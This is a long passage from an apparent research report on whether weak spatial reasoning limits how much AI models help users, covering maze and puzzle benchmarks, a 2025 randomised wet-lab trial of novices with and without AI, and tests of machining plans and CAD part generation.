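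These were small, cheap models. Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 did well with rows of characters on MazeBench, so this weakness may be mostly gone in stronger models.

### Writing a game as symbols

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small puzzle games without instructions, so players have to discover the rules and the goal by trying things. Each screen is a grid of up to 64 by 64 squares. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026), a paper about a system that plays the games, describes the input as a number for the colour of each square. The model therefore starts with the kind of grid that the Claude models struggled to extract from pictures.

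Scores depend on how many actions a player needs. An AI that takes ten times as many as the human baseline on a level earns 1% for that level, according to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the paper that introduced the games.

GPT-6 Astra's scores of 62.7% and 99.9% came from two harnesses that let it keep different amounts of its earlier work. With the standard harness, it kept only the notes it chose to write for itself. The other harness also kept its hidden reasoning between calls and condensed long histories. The 99.9% run used a slightly lower reasoning setting than the 62.7% run, which used the maximum. At that maximum setting, Astra scored 98.6% with the second harness. It also used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. The 99.9% run cost about $19,000, compared with $26,000 for the 62.7% run, presumably because the model didn't have to keep working out the same things.

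Astra described the games in symbols in its notes. One note that ARC Prize published reads "Turn 5: P=(24,20), empty, facing west", where P is the player's position and "empty" means the player is carrying nothing. Weaker models lose track of position and direction on long routes. In other notes, Astra wrote plans as short coded lists of moves. When a third harness let it run code, Astra wrote its own software for each game, including a maze solver and a program that compared Astra's predictions with what happened.

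Other companies' models have since caught up. By November 2026, ARC Prize listed GPT-6.2 at 100%, Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.09% and Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72%. These are very strong results on unfamiliar problems, but the games have fixed rules and tidy grids, so the scores don't show that a model can read a photograph of a workbench.

### Does a workaround count?

Rodriguez Salgado discounts high maze scores because people trace a route by eye and models don't. That's probably right about how models solve mazes, but a model that uses a grid still finds the route. It is also reasoning about space, as a carpenter does when working from written measurements instead of judging by eye.

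For someone testing whether AI could help cause harm, the method matters even less, because a correct answer is just as useful however the model found it. An evaluator who banned grids and notes to test "real" spatial reasoning would underestimate what a user could get from the model.

The cost of a workaround affects who can use it and when. GPT-5.5 at its low setting used about 1,100 tokens for each maze it solved, 36% fewer than GPT-5.4, and Gemini 3 Flash used about 15,000. Neither amount would deter a determined user. Astra's games cost much more. *Schema* (2026), another paper on the games, reports 55 games in this set, so the 99.9% run cost roughly $340 a game, compared with about $13 for a person's attempt.

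Time may be a bigger obstacle than money. GPT-5.5 took 29 seconds per maze at its best setting, which is fast enough for planning a job but too slow to help someone holding up a panel that has started to slip.

The workaround often fails on 20-by-20 mazes. GPT-5.5 answered four of ten correctly, and three of those four had no route to find. Rodriguez Salgado attributes the failures mainly to the search needing more tokens than allowed, but only two of the six failures hit the limit. In three others, the model gave the correct route length but the wrong moves. A higher token limit would probably help with some of these mazes but not all.

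Translating a spatial problem into symbols works best when the problem divides into distinct parts. *The Illusion of Replacement* (2026), a paper on where general models can stand in for specialised ones, concludes that language-based systems can reason about spatial relations expressed in symbols but are much less reliable with continuous shapes. A maze divides naturally into squares, but a grid fine enough to capture a warped panel or a hose that has to bend round a corner would be far bigger than 20 by 20.

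Failures may also come without warning. In Jiang and colleagues' mazes, most moves were legal even when the whole route was wrong, so a bad plan could look much like a good one. Someone following a bad route through a real building would soon walk into a wall and could tell the model, but the same kind of mistake is more serious in a job where errors don't show until the end.

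## Does the gap limit what AI adds for novices in a wet lab?

A wet lab is a laboratory where people handle real biological or chemical materials. The work takes visual judgment and manual skill as well as factual knowledge. A beginner has to tell healthy cells from dying ones, avoid contaminating sterile tools and measure tiny amounts of liquid. If weak spatial reasoning limits AI's help anywhere, it should limit it here.

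The best evidence comes from a 2025 trial, in which novices with AI models were no more likely to finish a demanding set of laboratory tasks than novices with only the internet. There is only weak evidence that the spatial gap explains this result. The clearest sign that AI helped was on a task that depends on visual inspection and physical handling, and many of the models' known mistakes were about DNA sequences.

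### The Active Site trial

Active Site, a nonprofit that studies AI in biology, ran the trial in Cambridge, Massachusetts, from June to August 2025. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports that 153 novices worked in a fully equipped laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions. None had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques, but about four in five were undergraduates and half came from biology-related fields, so they knew more science than most people.

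An independent statistician randomly assigned the participants to two groups. The 76 people in the internet group could use search engines, YouTube, textbooks and research papers, and could read forums but not post on them. The 77 people in the AI group had all of that plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, including Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5, o3 and, from its release in August, GPT-5. The models ran without the safety filters that screen for dangerous biology, so blocked answers should have been less of a problem than for an ordinary user. Before learning their group, everyone took a four-hour course on using AI models, which covered working with images.

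There were five tasks:

- pipetting, or measuring small volumes of liquid accurately
- cell culture, or keeping cells alive and growing
- molecular cloning, or assembling pieces of DNA
- producing a harmless virus
- measuring the amount of RNA in a sample

The researchers gave participants goals but no instructions, and staff would not answer technical questions. Participants had to find out for themselves what to do and which materials to ask for. They could try each task as often as they liked. The people who assessed the samples didn't know which group had made them.

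The main measure was how many people completed all three "core" tasks: cell culture, molecular cloning and virus production. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* explains that someone trying to build a virus from scratch would have to succeed at all three. The trial was easier than such a project in some ways, because the laboratory supplied the equipment and materials, and participants did the tasks separately instead of using the product of one in the next.

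### Four people against five

Four of the 77 people in the AI group completed the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 in the internet group. The risk ratio compares the two success rates:

(4 ÷ 77) ÷ (5 ÷ 76) = 5.2% ÷ 6.6% = 0.79

A ratio of 1 would mean that AI made no difference. There were too few successes to take the 0.79 literally, as meaning that people with AI were about a fifth less likely to finish. One more success in the AI group would have raised the ratio to 0.99, and two more to 1.18.

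The 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of true effects that fit the data, runs from 0.24 to 2.62. The result is therefore consistent with AI cutting people's chances to about a quarter or multiplying them by about two and a half.

The interval is so wide because the tasks were much harder than the researchers had expected. They had planned for 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to finish, and about 75 people per group would have given them a 90% chance of detecting that difference. Given the internet group's actual success rate, they calculate that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

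Odds are successes divided by failures. The internet group had five successes and 71 failures, a success rate of 6.6%. Doubling its odds would mean ten successes for every 71 failures, a rate of about 12%. If AI had raised the rate that much, a trial of this size would have missed the effect almost two times out of three. If AI had tripled the odds, for a success rate of about 17%, the trial would still have missed the effect about a quarter of the time.

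So the trial is fairly good evidence that mid-2025 models didn't lift novices to anywhere near the 40% its planners had in mind. But it provides very little evidence about whether the models made novices somewhat more likely to finish.

### Gains short of the finish

The individual tasks are more informative because more people succeeded at some of them. The table combines the success rates from Active Site with the risk ratios from Hong and colleagues.

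| Task | Internet | Internet and AI | Risk ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pipetting | 78% | 82% | 1.05 (0.89–1.25) |
| Cell culture | 55% | 69% | 1.25 (0.97–1.62) |
| Molecular cloning | 18% | 16% | 0.85 (0.42–1.69) |
| Virus production | 12% | 18% | 1.54 (0.72–3.29) |
| RNA measurement | 7% | 10% | 1.58 (0.57–4.43) |
| All three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.79 (0.24–2.62) |

The AI group did better on four of the five tasks, but every interval includes 1. Participants had to succeed at cell culture before they could attempt virus production, so part of the AI group's lead on that task may just mean that more of its members got to attempt it.

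The strongest sign that AI helped is in cell culture. If AI made no difference, the AI group would still come out at least this far ahead about 6% of the time by chance, which narrowly misses the usual 5% cutoff. Among the 128 people who attended almost every session, 80% of the AI group and 62.5% of the internet group succeeded, a difference that passes the cutoff. This comparison is less reliable, since it leaves out people who gave up, possibly because their work was going badly. The researchers also tested several tasks without adjusting for the greater chance that at least one would show a difference by luck.

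The AI group was also faster. It succeeded at cell culture about six days sooner on average and needed fewer attempts. It needed a median of five attempts at pipetting, compared with eight.

Because the numbers were small, the researchers fitted one statistical model to all five tasks. The model uses the results from each task to improve the estimates for the others, and it accounts for some people being better at every task. It estimates the gain from AI on a typical task of this kind at a factor of 1.42, with a 95% interval of 0.74 to 2.62 and about an 86% probability that the true effect is positive. The best guess is therefore a modest benefit, but the interval still includes a modest harm, and the researchers chose this analysis after the main result turned out to be uninformative.

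They also split the last four tasks into 22 steps and counted how many people reached each one. The AI group was ahead at 21 of them, all but the last step of molecular cloning. This is weaker evidence than 21 independent results would be, because anyone who reaches the fifth step of a task has also passed the first four. A few people who start well can therefore put their group ahead throughout a task. Still, AI probably helped people start the tasks and get further into them.

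### Videos, photographs and two kinds of seeing

Participants in both groups of the trial named YouTube as the most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model. This is the main evidence that weak spatial reasoning limited AI's help. Hong and colleagues suggest that some skills, such as keeping a sample sterile or judging by eye whether cells are healthy, may be easier to convey by demonstration than by text.

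The comparison is a little unfair to AI because it counted each model separately. People who liked AI might have split their answers among ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, and together those answers could have outnumbered YouTube's. The AI group also used AI models more often than any single website.

A preference for video doesn't show that the models reasoned badly about space, either. Weak spatial reasoning mostly affects a model's ability to look at the user's bench and notice that something is in the wrong place. YouTube helps with a different problem, which is that users need to see a technique to copy it. Even a professor who understood the bench perfectly would struggle, using only text messages, to show someone how to hold a pipette.

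Both groups could use YouTube, so the trial measured what AI added for people who could already watch demonstrations. Participants could often look up what the models couldn't show them. In the internet group, people who searched YouTube more were somewhat more likely to succeed at cell culture. That link was weaker in the AI group, as you'd expect if AI partly replaced the videos, but the difference in the strength of the link could easily be due to chance.

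Photographs are a more direct test of the first kind of seeing. About 60% of the AI group uploaded images to a model, and the number they uploaded didn't predict success at cell culture. If the main obstacle was that the models couldn't see the bench, and photographs fixed that, people who uploaded more of them should have done better.

This is weaker evidence against the spatial explanation than it first appears. People may send more photographs when things are going wrong. Uploading more photographs also wouldn't help if the models couldn't make sense of them, and that would itself be the kind of spatial or visual failure in question. The estimate is imprecise too, and is compatible with a moderate benefit or a moderate harm. The image count covers only OpenAI's and Google's models, because the researchers couldn't export files from Claude, which accounted for about a quarter of AI use.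 Some of the 40% who "never" uploaded an image may therefore have sent images to Claude.

One of the trial's researchers, writing for METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, cites that 40% as a possible sign that participants were slow to learn to use the models well. If so, the trial may underestimate what a more practised user could get from the same models.

The best models available around the time of the trial could interpret some laboratory photographs. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes questions that pair an image with something a novice would ask, such as how to identify colonies in a dish or interpret the reading on a piece of equipment. Experts scored between 42% and 64% on the three sets of questions, and models first outscored them in mid-2025. But recognising what is in a dish takes less spatial reasoning than working out which way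 round a part goes. The institute also chose the images, whereas novices in the trial had to realise that a photograph would help and then take a useful one.

### The hands-on task gained more than the one on paper

The pattern across tasks is the best argument against the spatial explanation. The researchers who planned the trial assumed AI would raise success at cell culture by only 5 percentage points, from 53% to 58%, and at molecular cloning by 27 points, from 58.5% to 85.5%. This was reasonable, because people traditionally learn cell culture from a mentor at the bench, while much of the difficulty in cloning lies in choosing the right DNA fragments and materials, which someone can do on a screen.

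The results came out the other way round. The AI group was 14 points ahead at cell culture and 3 points behind at cloning. (Hong and colleagues write that novices without AI did much better at cell culture than anticipated, although the 53% they had assumed was very close to the 55% they saw.)

The participants' conversations with the models suggest why. The models gave usable step-by-step instructions for cell culture, but for cloning they often produced wrong DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials. The AI group requested their first materials sooner than the internet group, but they were no quicker to request the right ones. The cloning mistakes were errors of knowledge and symbol handling, which a model with perfect spatial reasoning could still make.

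These errors may have mattered a lot for the main result. Only 12 people in the AI group succeeded at cloning, compared with 53 at cell culture, so at most 12 could have completed the core tasks, however skilled they were with their hands. Better advice on cloning would have raised that limit, but it might not have raised the final score by much, since only 14 people in the group managed virus production.

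A later analysis supports this reading. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reviewed the participants' transcripts with colleagues from the biosecurity group SecureBio and the research organisation RAND. They found that the models frequently gave incorrect advice, and concluded that a lack of tacit knowledge wasn't the only barrier. Their main example involves wrong DNA fragments and a wrong choice of assembly method.

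Such mistakes were hard for novices to catch. An expert who gets a wrong sequence may notice that it looks odd and ask again, but a beginner may not find out until the experiment fails days later. Over the eight weeks, the AI group became less convinced that AI was helping them, while the internet group became more convinced that it would have helped.

Cell culture's lead is consistent with spatial reasoning mattering there, if users supply that skill themselves. The model would provide the next step, and the person would look at the dish and carry it out. A model that could also look at the dish reliably might have helped more, but the trial couldn't test this because everyone in the AI group had access to the same models.

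### A reasoning test that wasn't a spatial test

One result from the trial seems as if it might settle the question. Participants who scored higher on "nonverbal reasoning" were more likely to succeed at cell culture. Each additional standard deviation, a measure of how spread out the scores were, multiplied the odds of success by 1.91. If one person had a 55% chance of success, someone scoring one standard deviation higher would have a chance of about 70%.

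The test was a short digital version of Raven's 2 Progressive Matrices. People taking this type of test see a pattern with a missing piece and choose the piece that completes it. The items are visual, but psychologists mainly use them to measure general reasoning. They don't require people to rotate a solid object, imagine a room from another side or predict how parts will fit. The link between test scores and cell culture could mean that spatial thinkers do better, or just that people who are good at solving unfamiliar problems do better at work that is new to them.

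The test's timing is another reason for caution. The researchers gave it at the end of the study, and only 127 people took it, so the results exclude many dropouts. Those who took it scored about 115 on average, on a scale where the general population averages 100.

For the spatial question, it matters more whether AI helped high scorers and low scorers by different amounts. High scorers should have gained more if people needed good spatial skills to turn a model's text into action, and low scorers should have gained more if AI made up for weak skills. The researchers found no sign of either, but their estimate was too imprecise to rule out a substantial difference in either direction. The link between test scores and success was nearly the same size in the internet group and the AI group (1.95 and 1.84). It was statistically significant only in the internet group, but that is probably noise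 rather than a sign that AI helped low scorers catch up.

This trial didn't isolate spatial ability in either the models or the people. The researchers varied only access to AI, which brought knowledge, planning, image reading and errors together. The popularity of YouTube could be taken as evidence that spatial weakness limits AI's help, and the cell culture result as evidence that it doesn't. The case for doubt is stronger, because the documented DNA errors offer another explanation for the poor cloning result.

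### Two smaller trials

Romero-Severson and colleagues at Los Alamos National Laboratory got more encouraging results for AI from a much smaller pilot. They asked ten laboratory employees with no wet-lab experience to carry out a common three-day procedure with bacteria and a harmless protein. Five could use OpenAI's o1 model and the internet, and the other five could use only the internet.

On the first attempt, three of the five people with AI completed the procedure, compared with one of the five who had the internet but no AI. The difference came mostly on the second day, when three of five people in the AI group succeeded, compared with one of the four remaining in the internet group. Second attempts raised the AI group's total to four. The paper gives the internet group's total as three, but its description of the second attempts adds up to only two.

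Only four people across both groups succeeded on the first attempt, which is too few to show that AI helped. If AI made no difference, at least three of those four would still be in the AI group about a quarter of the time by chance. Experts also stepped in when participants got stuck, which probably helped both groups and may have hidden some of the difference between them. The researchers call the study a pilot and put more weight on what they observed than on the score.

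The researchers had expected beginners to prefer the video version of ChatGPT, the one that described a nonexistent red button, to text, but they observed that volunteers generally found it distracting and ended up relying on written instructions. In the final study, people using o1 with text complained instead that its answers were often so long and detailed that reading them slowed the work down.

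The popularity of YouTube in the Active Site trial is compatible with this, because novices used YouTube to watch someone skilled, and could pause and replay the video. With the video chatbot, the model was supposed to watch the novice's equipment and give instructions. The red button suggests that the model wasn't good at this, so people had good reason to go back to text. Video chat may have improved since then, so the comparison is worth repeating with a current model.

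An earlier pilot raises doubts about how much tacit knowledge novices lack. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) describes a 2024 trial in which eight people followed basic laboratory procedures, some with Claude and some with only the internet. AI made no visible difference, but everyone did surprisingly well, which left little room for it to improve their results. The procedures were simple, though, and the low success rates at cloning and virus production in the Active Site trial suggest that novices would do worse at harder ones.

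Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) go further in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*. Drawing on about 60 years of combined laboratory experience, they and their SecureBio colleagues warn that people who work on biosecurity may rely too much on beginners' inexperience as a safeguard. Their view gets some support from cell culture, which more than half of the novices without AI learned in eight weeks with no teacher. But many others didn't, and few people in either group completed the harder tasks.

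### What forecasters expected

The Active Site result surprised people, and we can tell by how much because the Forecasting Research Institute collected predictions beforehand. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, reports on 77 people: 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists.

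The median forecast was that 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group would complete the core tasks. The actual figures were 6.6% and 5.2%. Superforecasters came closest, with medians of 8% and 16%. Virologists were furthest off, with medians of 30% and 40%, but there were only 17 of them, so the ranking is a little uncertain.

The virologists' main error was to greatly overestimate what novices could do even without AI, perhaps because work they do every week no longer seems hard to them. They expected a fairly small relative gain from AI, from 30% to 40%. That is a ratio of about 1.33, close to the trial's pooled estimate of 1.42.

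The trial also doesn't rule out the relative gain that the typical forecaster expected. That forecast had AI raising the success rate from 12% to 27%, a factor of 2.25, and the trial's interval for the risk ratio extends to 2.62. The forecasters were clearly wrong about how many novices would finish, but they may have been less wrong about how much AI multiplies a novice's chances.

Three months after the first survey, 65 of the forecasters answered again, now knowing the results. Most lowered their forecasts for how people with AI would do in future trials. Their median forecast was that 7% of the AI group would succeed in a repeat with 2026 models, and 11% in a repeat in 2030. These forecasts look low, because the 2025 trial couldn't distinguish 5% from 12% and models have improved a great deal since.

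### Newer models and more experienced users

The 7% forecast rests on one small set of results, and no one seems to have published a wet-lab trial that would test it. As of early December 2026, there is also no public trial of whether AI helps experienced people in a laboratory. The 2025 trial was out of date before it ended, since METR counts four new leading models released while it was running.

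Current models seem likely to give better advice. Rodriguez and colleagues show that models' advice became more accurate between mid-2025 and 2026. A 2026 model chose the right DNA fragments and assembly method where a 2025 model had chosen the wrong ones. If the trial were repeated and AI now helped with cloning, that would suggest that wrong facts had been holding novices back. If advice improved and novices still failed at the same rate, more likely explanations would be the novices' manual skill and observation, or the models' poor view of the bench.

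In November 2026, OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduced BioBasicsBench, a set of 100 routine tasks in which a model interprets raw experimental data. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra improved on GPT-5.6 Sol, but that models still fall short in some areas. Interpreting data is only part of lab work, and the benchmark includes no hands-on tasks.

The UK AI Security Institute reports from its own laboratory studies that novices with an AI model can succeed at hard tasks. It also found that people who used the model more were more likely to succeed, whereas Hong and colleagues found no clear link between the amount of AI use and success at cell culture. The institute's summary gives no success rates and no comparison with people who had only the internet, so it doesn't show how much of the success was due to AI. Heavy users may also have been more determined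 people who would have done well anyway.

Experienced users could gain either more or less from AI than novices do. They can spot a wrong sequence and ask sharper questions, so a model's mistakes should set them back less. But they need less help, and they already have the practical skills that a novice might hope to get from AI.

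## Does the gap limit help with mechanical engineering?

Mechanical engineering depends on shape at almost every step, so weak spatial reasoning should hinder AI models more there than in a wet lab. It clearly did in April 2025, when Adam Karvonen, an AI researcher who has also worked as a machinist, asked the leading models of the time how to make a simple brass part and they all made major mistakes. In *Frontier AI Models Still Fail at Basic Physical Tasks* (2025), Karvonen sorted those mistakes into visual and physical errors.

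Since then, models have become much better at reproducing a part's shape, but there is much weaker evidence that they can design a working part or plan how to make one.

### A simple brass part

Machining means cutting a part out of a solid piece of material. A lathe spins the material against a cutting tool, while a milling machine spins the tool and moves it across clamped material. Karvonen's part needed both machines. It was a rod about 5 millimetres across and more than ten times as long, with threads, two flat faces and small holes in its sides. He says most machinists would consider it routine.

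Most models failed to identify the part's shape correctly, before they got to the machining. Claude 3.7, GPT-4.5 and o1-pro missed the flat faces or the holes, or described holes that weren't there. A machining plan for the wrong shape is useless, however much the model knows about cutting metal. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro did better. On about one attempt in four, it identified most of the main features without inventing others.

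Only Gemini's plans therefore revealed much about physical reasoning. The other models' bad steps might have come only from misreading the picture, but Gemini proposed bad steps even when it described the part fairly accurately. It did not account for the risk that such a thin rod would bend away from the tool or vibrate against it. When Karvonen asked about this, Gemini suggested pressing a support against the free end, which is the standard remedy for long parts but could easily make this one bow.

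Gemini also tended to propose clamping one end of the rod, machining the other end, and then rotating the clamp to drill a hole in the first end. The drill can't reach that end because it is still inside the clamp. Karvonen lists this with the physical errors, though he also calls it a failure of spatial reasoning. A model with good enough spatial reasoning would avoid this error, but it might still produce plans that fail because thin brass bends.

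Newer models have replaced all the ones Karvonen tested, but the physical errors may persist. He has since tried newer models, including Claude Fable 5, on the same part, and reports some progress at identifying its features but little or none at spatial and mechanical reasoning.

### Two parts for a lathe

Andy, a mechanical engineer and co-founder of the company Amodo, ran a more systematic test in 2026. In *Frontier models can (sometimes) plan how to machine simple parts*, Andy gave models engineering drawings of two parts to make on a lathe.

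The models had to return their plans in a fixed format, listing each operation with its tool and measurements. A program then ran about 30 to 50 pass-or-fail checks on each plan. Some tested the order of the work, such as whether rough cuts came before finishing cuts. Others tested whether the final diameters were within tolerance, meaning close enough to the size on the drawing.

The models usually got the order of operations right and finished most surfaces to the correct size. Andy had also set a trap in the list of materials, a metal bar that was big enough to contain the part but left only 5 millimetres for holding the bar and cutting the part free. Every model rejected it every time. That looks like an advance on Gemini's impossible clamping, but a model could rule out the bar by subtracting one length from another, without any spatial reasoning about the lathe.

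Other mistakes had more to do with planning ahead. A machinist turning a part on a lathe has to cut a little past its end to leave room for separating it from the bar. Most models omitted this extra cut more than half the time, though Gemini was an exception. Models sometimes mixed up two diameters on the harder drawing. They also left out steps they had gotten right elsewhere, such as supporting the free end of the part.

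No model produced a fully working plan for the harder part. Many answers to it couldn't be scored, apparently because the models got lost in long reasoning, and Claude Opus 4.6 was particularly prone to this. So some of the failures may be due more to the length of the task or the answer format than to a poor understanding of machining.

Andy also let the models review their plans before submitting them. Some got no guidance, some got a sentence on what to consider, and some got 20 lines of hints about common mistakes. None of this raised scores, which is a little surprising because hints ought to help with forgotten steps, even if they don't help a model that has misunderstood the drawing.

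Both tests are small. Karvonen used one part and Andy used two, and each engineer chose the parts, wrote the prompts and decided what counted as a mistake. Neither test gives scores for human machinists or describes making a part from a model's plan. Karvonen judged the plans by reading them, so another machinist might disagree with some of his verdicts. Andy's checks are easier to repeat, but a fixed mark scheme can penalise a good plan that its author didn't think of. The tests are useful for learning what kinds of mistake models make, but not for estimating how common those mistakes are across engineering.

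### Why a plan that scores 98% can ruin the part

Andy argues that a plan generally has to pass every check to guarantee a usable part, because later steps depend on earlier ones. If the plan leaves out a support, the metal bends, and every measurement after that is wrong.

A few mistakes are harmless. Choosing a clamp with four jaws instead of three only makes the setup slower. But plans that scored between 95% and 100% usually contained at least one error that would have ruined the part.

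Even when mistakes are rare, a longer plan is more likely to contain one. As with the junctions in a maze, a model that passes each check with probability *p* has a *p*^40 chance of passing all 40, assuming the checks are independent.

| Chance of passing each check | Chance of passing all 40 |
|---|---|
| 95% | 13% |
| 98% | 45% |
| 99% | 67% |
| 99.7% | 89% |

A model that gets 98% of checks right would therefore produce a flawed plan more often than not. For 90% of its plans to be flawless, it could get only about one check in 380 wrong.

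Independence is only an approximation, and it can underestimate or overestimate the share of flawless plans. If every slip failed four checks at once, as a missing support might, a model could average 98% with 80% of its plans flawless. A model that always forgot the same one of the 40 steps would average 97.5% and never produce a flawless plan.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 reports results on 1,235 legal tasks, each marked against a list of criteria. The model met 90.81% of the criteria on average but met every criterion on only 19.09% of the tasks.

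If the criteria had been independent, the second figure would have been far lower. The median task had 56 criteria, and at 90.81% each, the model would meet all 56 about 0.5% of the time. Even with 23 criteria, the fewest for any task, it would succeed about 11% of the time. The mistakes must therefore have been concentrated in some of the tasks. Machining mistakes may cluster more or less than legal ones, but in both fields the average score is a poor guide to how often the whole job is correct.

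### Rebuilding a shape from pictures

Models do much better when they only have to copy a shape. Some computer-aided design (CAD) software lets engineers describe a part as a short program, such as one that draws a circle, stretches it into a cylinder and cuts a hole. *BenchCAD* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) contains 17,900 of these programs for 106 families of industrial parts, including bolts, springs, brackets and gears. In the benchmark's best-known task, a model sees four views of a part and writes a program to rebuild it.

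GPT-6 Astra scored 95.9% on BenchCAD, according to OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*. A table in the announcement also lists scores of 84.3% for Claude Fable 5.1, 83.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 67.5% for Claude Fable 5.

The Claude scores come from runs with modified settings. Anthropic corrected a mistake in the instructions that swapped the camera positions, accepted a type of output that the original grader rejected for its style, and graded the last program in each answer instead of the first. These changes mostly remove unfair failures, so they probably don't explain why Claude scored lower than Astra. Anthropic also used a random sample of 1,000 parts, which it says gives nearly the same scores as the full set.

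Tools made far more difference than these settings. Fable 5.1 scored 43.7% without tools and 84.3% when it could run code and crop images, which let it check its drafts visually. In the lathe test, reviewing the plan didn't help. One likely reason is that rereading its own plan gives a model no new information, whereas an image of a draft can show that a hole is missing.

A score of 95.9% doesn't mean that Astra got 95.9% of the parts right. The grader divides both the target and the model's version into small cubes, then calculates how much they overlap:

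overlap = cubes inside both shapes ÷ cubes inside at least one of them

The benchmark score is the average overlap. Consider a metal plate 100 millimetres square and 10 millimetres thick, with a 6-millimetre bolt hole near each corner. If a model puts all four holes in the wrong places, so that none of them overlaps a correct one, the overlap is still about 97.7%. That beats Astra's average, but the plate won't bolt onto anything. (Astra's average could also come from many perfect parts and a few complete failures, which would be better news for its users.)

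Zhang and colleagues found errors of this kind in the models they tested in the spring of 2026. The faulty parts would all look roughly right in a thumbnail, but a bolt drawn by GPT-5.3 had no thread, and another part faced the wrong way. A spring had evenly spaced coils right to its ends, although its standard calls for flattened ends that it can rest on.

Reading the pictures was a large part of the problem. The best model scored 0.587 out of 1 on questions about pictures of parts. The best score was about 0.838 when the questions came with the parts' programs instead of pictures. Models also did better on mazes and room layouts when they received the scene as symbols.

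Newer models have improved quickly on a harder version of the benchmark, BenchCAD 2.1, which includes rebuilding parts and assemblies from engineering drawings and wiring circuit boards. *BenchCAD’s Latest Score Suggests a Very Fast AI-CAD Future* (Stevenson, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.1 scored 0.444 on it with tools, and its successor, Fable 5.2, scored 0.835. Anyone who relied on the Fable 5.1 result would now badly underestimate what models can do.

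### Designing a part that works

When a model copies a shelf bracket, someone else has already decided how thick the bracket should be and where the screws go. A designer has to work these out from what the bracket is for, such as holding 20 kilograms of books on a particular wall. Whoever makes the bracket then has to choose a material and a process, and know how far off each dimension can be before the bracket no longer fits. BenchCAD tests little of this. Zhang and colleagues say it doesn't check parts against the full manufacturing tolerances or material requirements in engineering standards.

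A few tests from 2026 get closer. Chen, Xia and Mao (2026), in *Parametric CAD Bench v3*, gave 13 combinations of model and software 100 tasks in FreeCAD, a free design program. They scored each part for its overall shape (*g*) and for whether its named dimensions matched the specification (*s*), both on a scale from 0 to 1, and combined the two:

score = 2*gs* ÷ (*g* + *s*)

With this formula, a perfect shape earns nothing if the dimensions score zero, and the other way round.

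Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest overall score in September 2026, at 61.03%. It did best at rebuilding parts from engineering drawings, where it scored 84.66%, compared with 62.64% for the earlier Opus 5 using the same agent software, Claude Code. But no system scored above 44.37% on the 30 tasks that required building a part from a written description and then producing an edited version, and all 13 systems scored zero on five of those tasks.

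Reading drawings may no longer be the main obstacle for the strongest model. Opus 5.5 scored lower when it had to create a part from text (50.87%) than it did on the drawing tasks, which suggests that creating the part is now harder for it than reading the drawing, although the two sets of tasks involve different parts and aren't directly comparable. Reading drawings is still the main obstacle for some other systems, since eight of the 13 scored between 8% and 31% on the drawing tasks.

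Two of the parts, a flat plate with 86 specified dimensions and a connector with 44, show how uneven the results are. Claude Fable 5.1 rebuilt the plate almost perfectly. On the connector it got every dimension right, but its shape score was only 0.265, which gave it a combined score of 0.419. Opus 5 rebuilt the connector perfectly but scored zero on the plate.

Some of the low scores may be unfair. The grader gives credit for a dimension only if it can find and measure it in the file, and it compares shapes with a single reference model, so it can penalise an unusual but valid way of building the part. The checks are also lenient, normally allowing an error of 1%. On a 50-millimetre part that is half a millimetre, which is fine for a bracket but far too loose for a shaft that has to turn in a bearing. Chen and colleagues say that passing their checks doesn't certify that a part is ready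 to manufacture.

Other benchmarks test whether parts do their job. *CADEngBench* (2026) compares how designs respond to simulated loads and checks whether parts join correctly. Models struggled with precise assembly and with edits that had to preserve a part's function. A design program could run without errors and still produce a part that didn't serve its purpose. *CAD-bench* has 17 tasks that range from basic solids to matching screw threads and working gear trains. Its simulations can catch a gear that looks right but doesn't turn the next one.

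Engineers usually find such problems by testing a design and changing it. Son, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improving CAD Generation Agents with Finite Element Analysis as Feedback*, argue that AI design systems don't iterate as engineers do or evaluate what engineering requires. Their approach gives the system feedback from finite element analysis, which calculates how a part will bend or stretch under load. This should help with a bracket that is too thin, as long as someone has told the system how much the bracket must hold.

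*CADBench* (2026), a separate benchmark despite its name, compared eleven systems on 18,000 samples and found that their ranking changed with the metric. Quality also fell as shapes became more complex, so good results on simple parts may not carry over to complicated ones.

### Who catches the mistakes?

All of these tests score the model's output, so none of them measures uplift. Uplift depends a lot on whether the user can spot the mistake, as with the wrong DNA sequences in the wet-lab trial. A machinist could fix the blocked hole in Gemini's plan and keep any sound steps, but a beginner might not notice the problem until the rod was in the machine.

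GPT-6 Astra cost about $3 and took 14 minutes per task in Chen and colleagues' test, so a user could easily ask for ten versions of a part. But that helps only if the user can tell which version is right, by measuring it, simulating it or making it.

Tests by the architect Gallagher (2026) suggest how much the user's skill can matter. In *AI Can Draw Blueprints Now*, he tried 13 models on technical drawing. In the spring of 2026, the strongest still produced only crude drawings. By October, Claude Opus 5.5 could draw simple buildings well enough for a permit application, but it needed "some skilled guidance", which Gallagher could give because he already knew what a good set of drawings looks like.

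## Can tools and robots make up for the gap?

A person working with an AI model can supply spatial skill that the model lacks, and sometimes a machine can too. If someone has already trained a robot arm to pick up cups, the model only has to choose which cup. If a laboratory robot keeps everything in a fixed place, the model only has to write a list of moves.

Experiments from 2026 show that tools can make up for much of the gap and models are getting better at using them. Tools have helped much less with tight fits and with tracking a moving robot's position. Automated laboratory equipment avoids most of the spatial problem, but people still have to set it up and handle faults.

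### Four ways to control a robot

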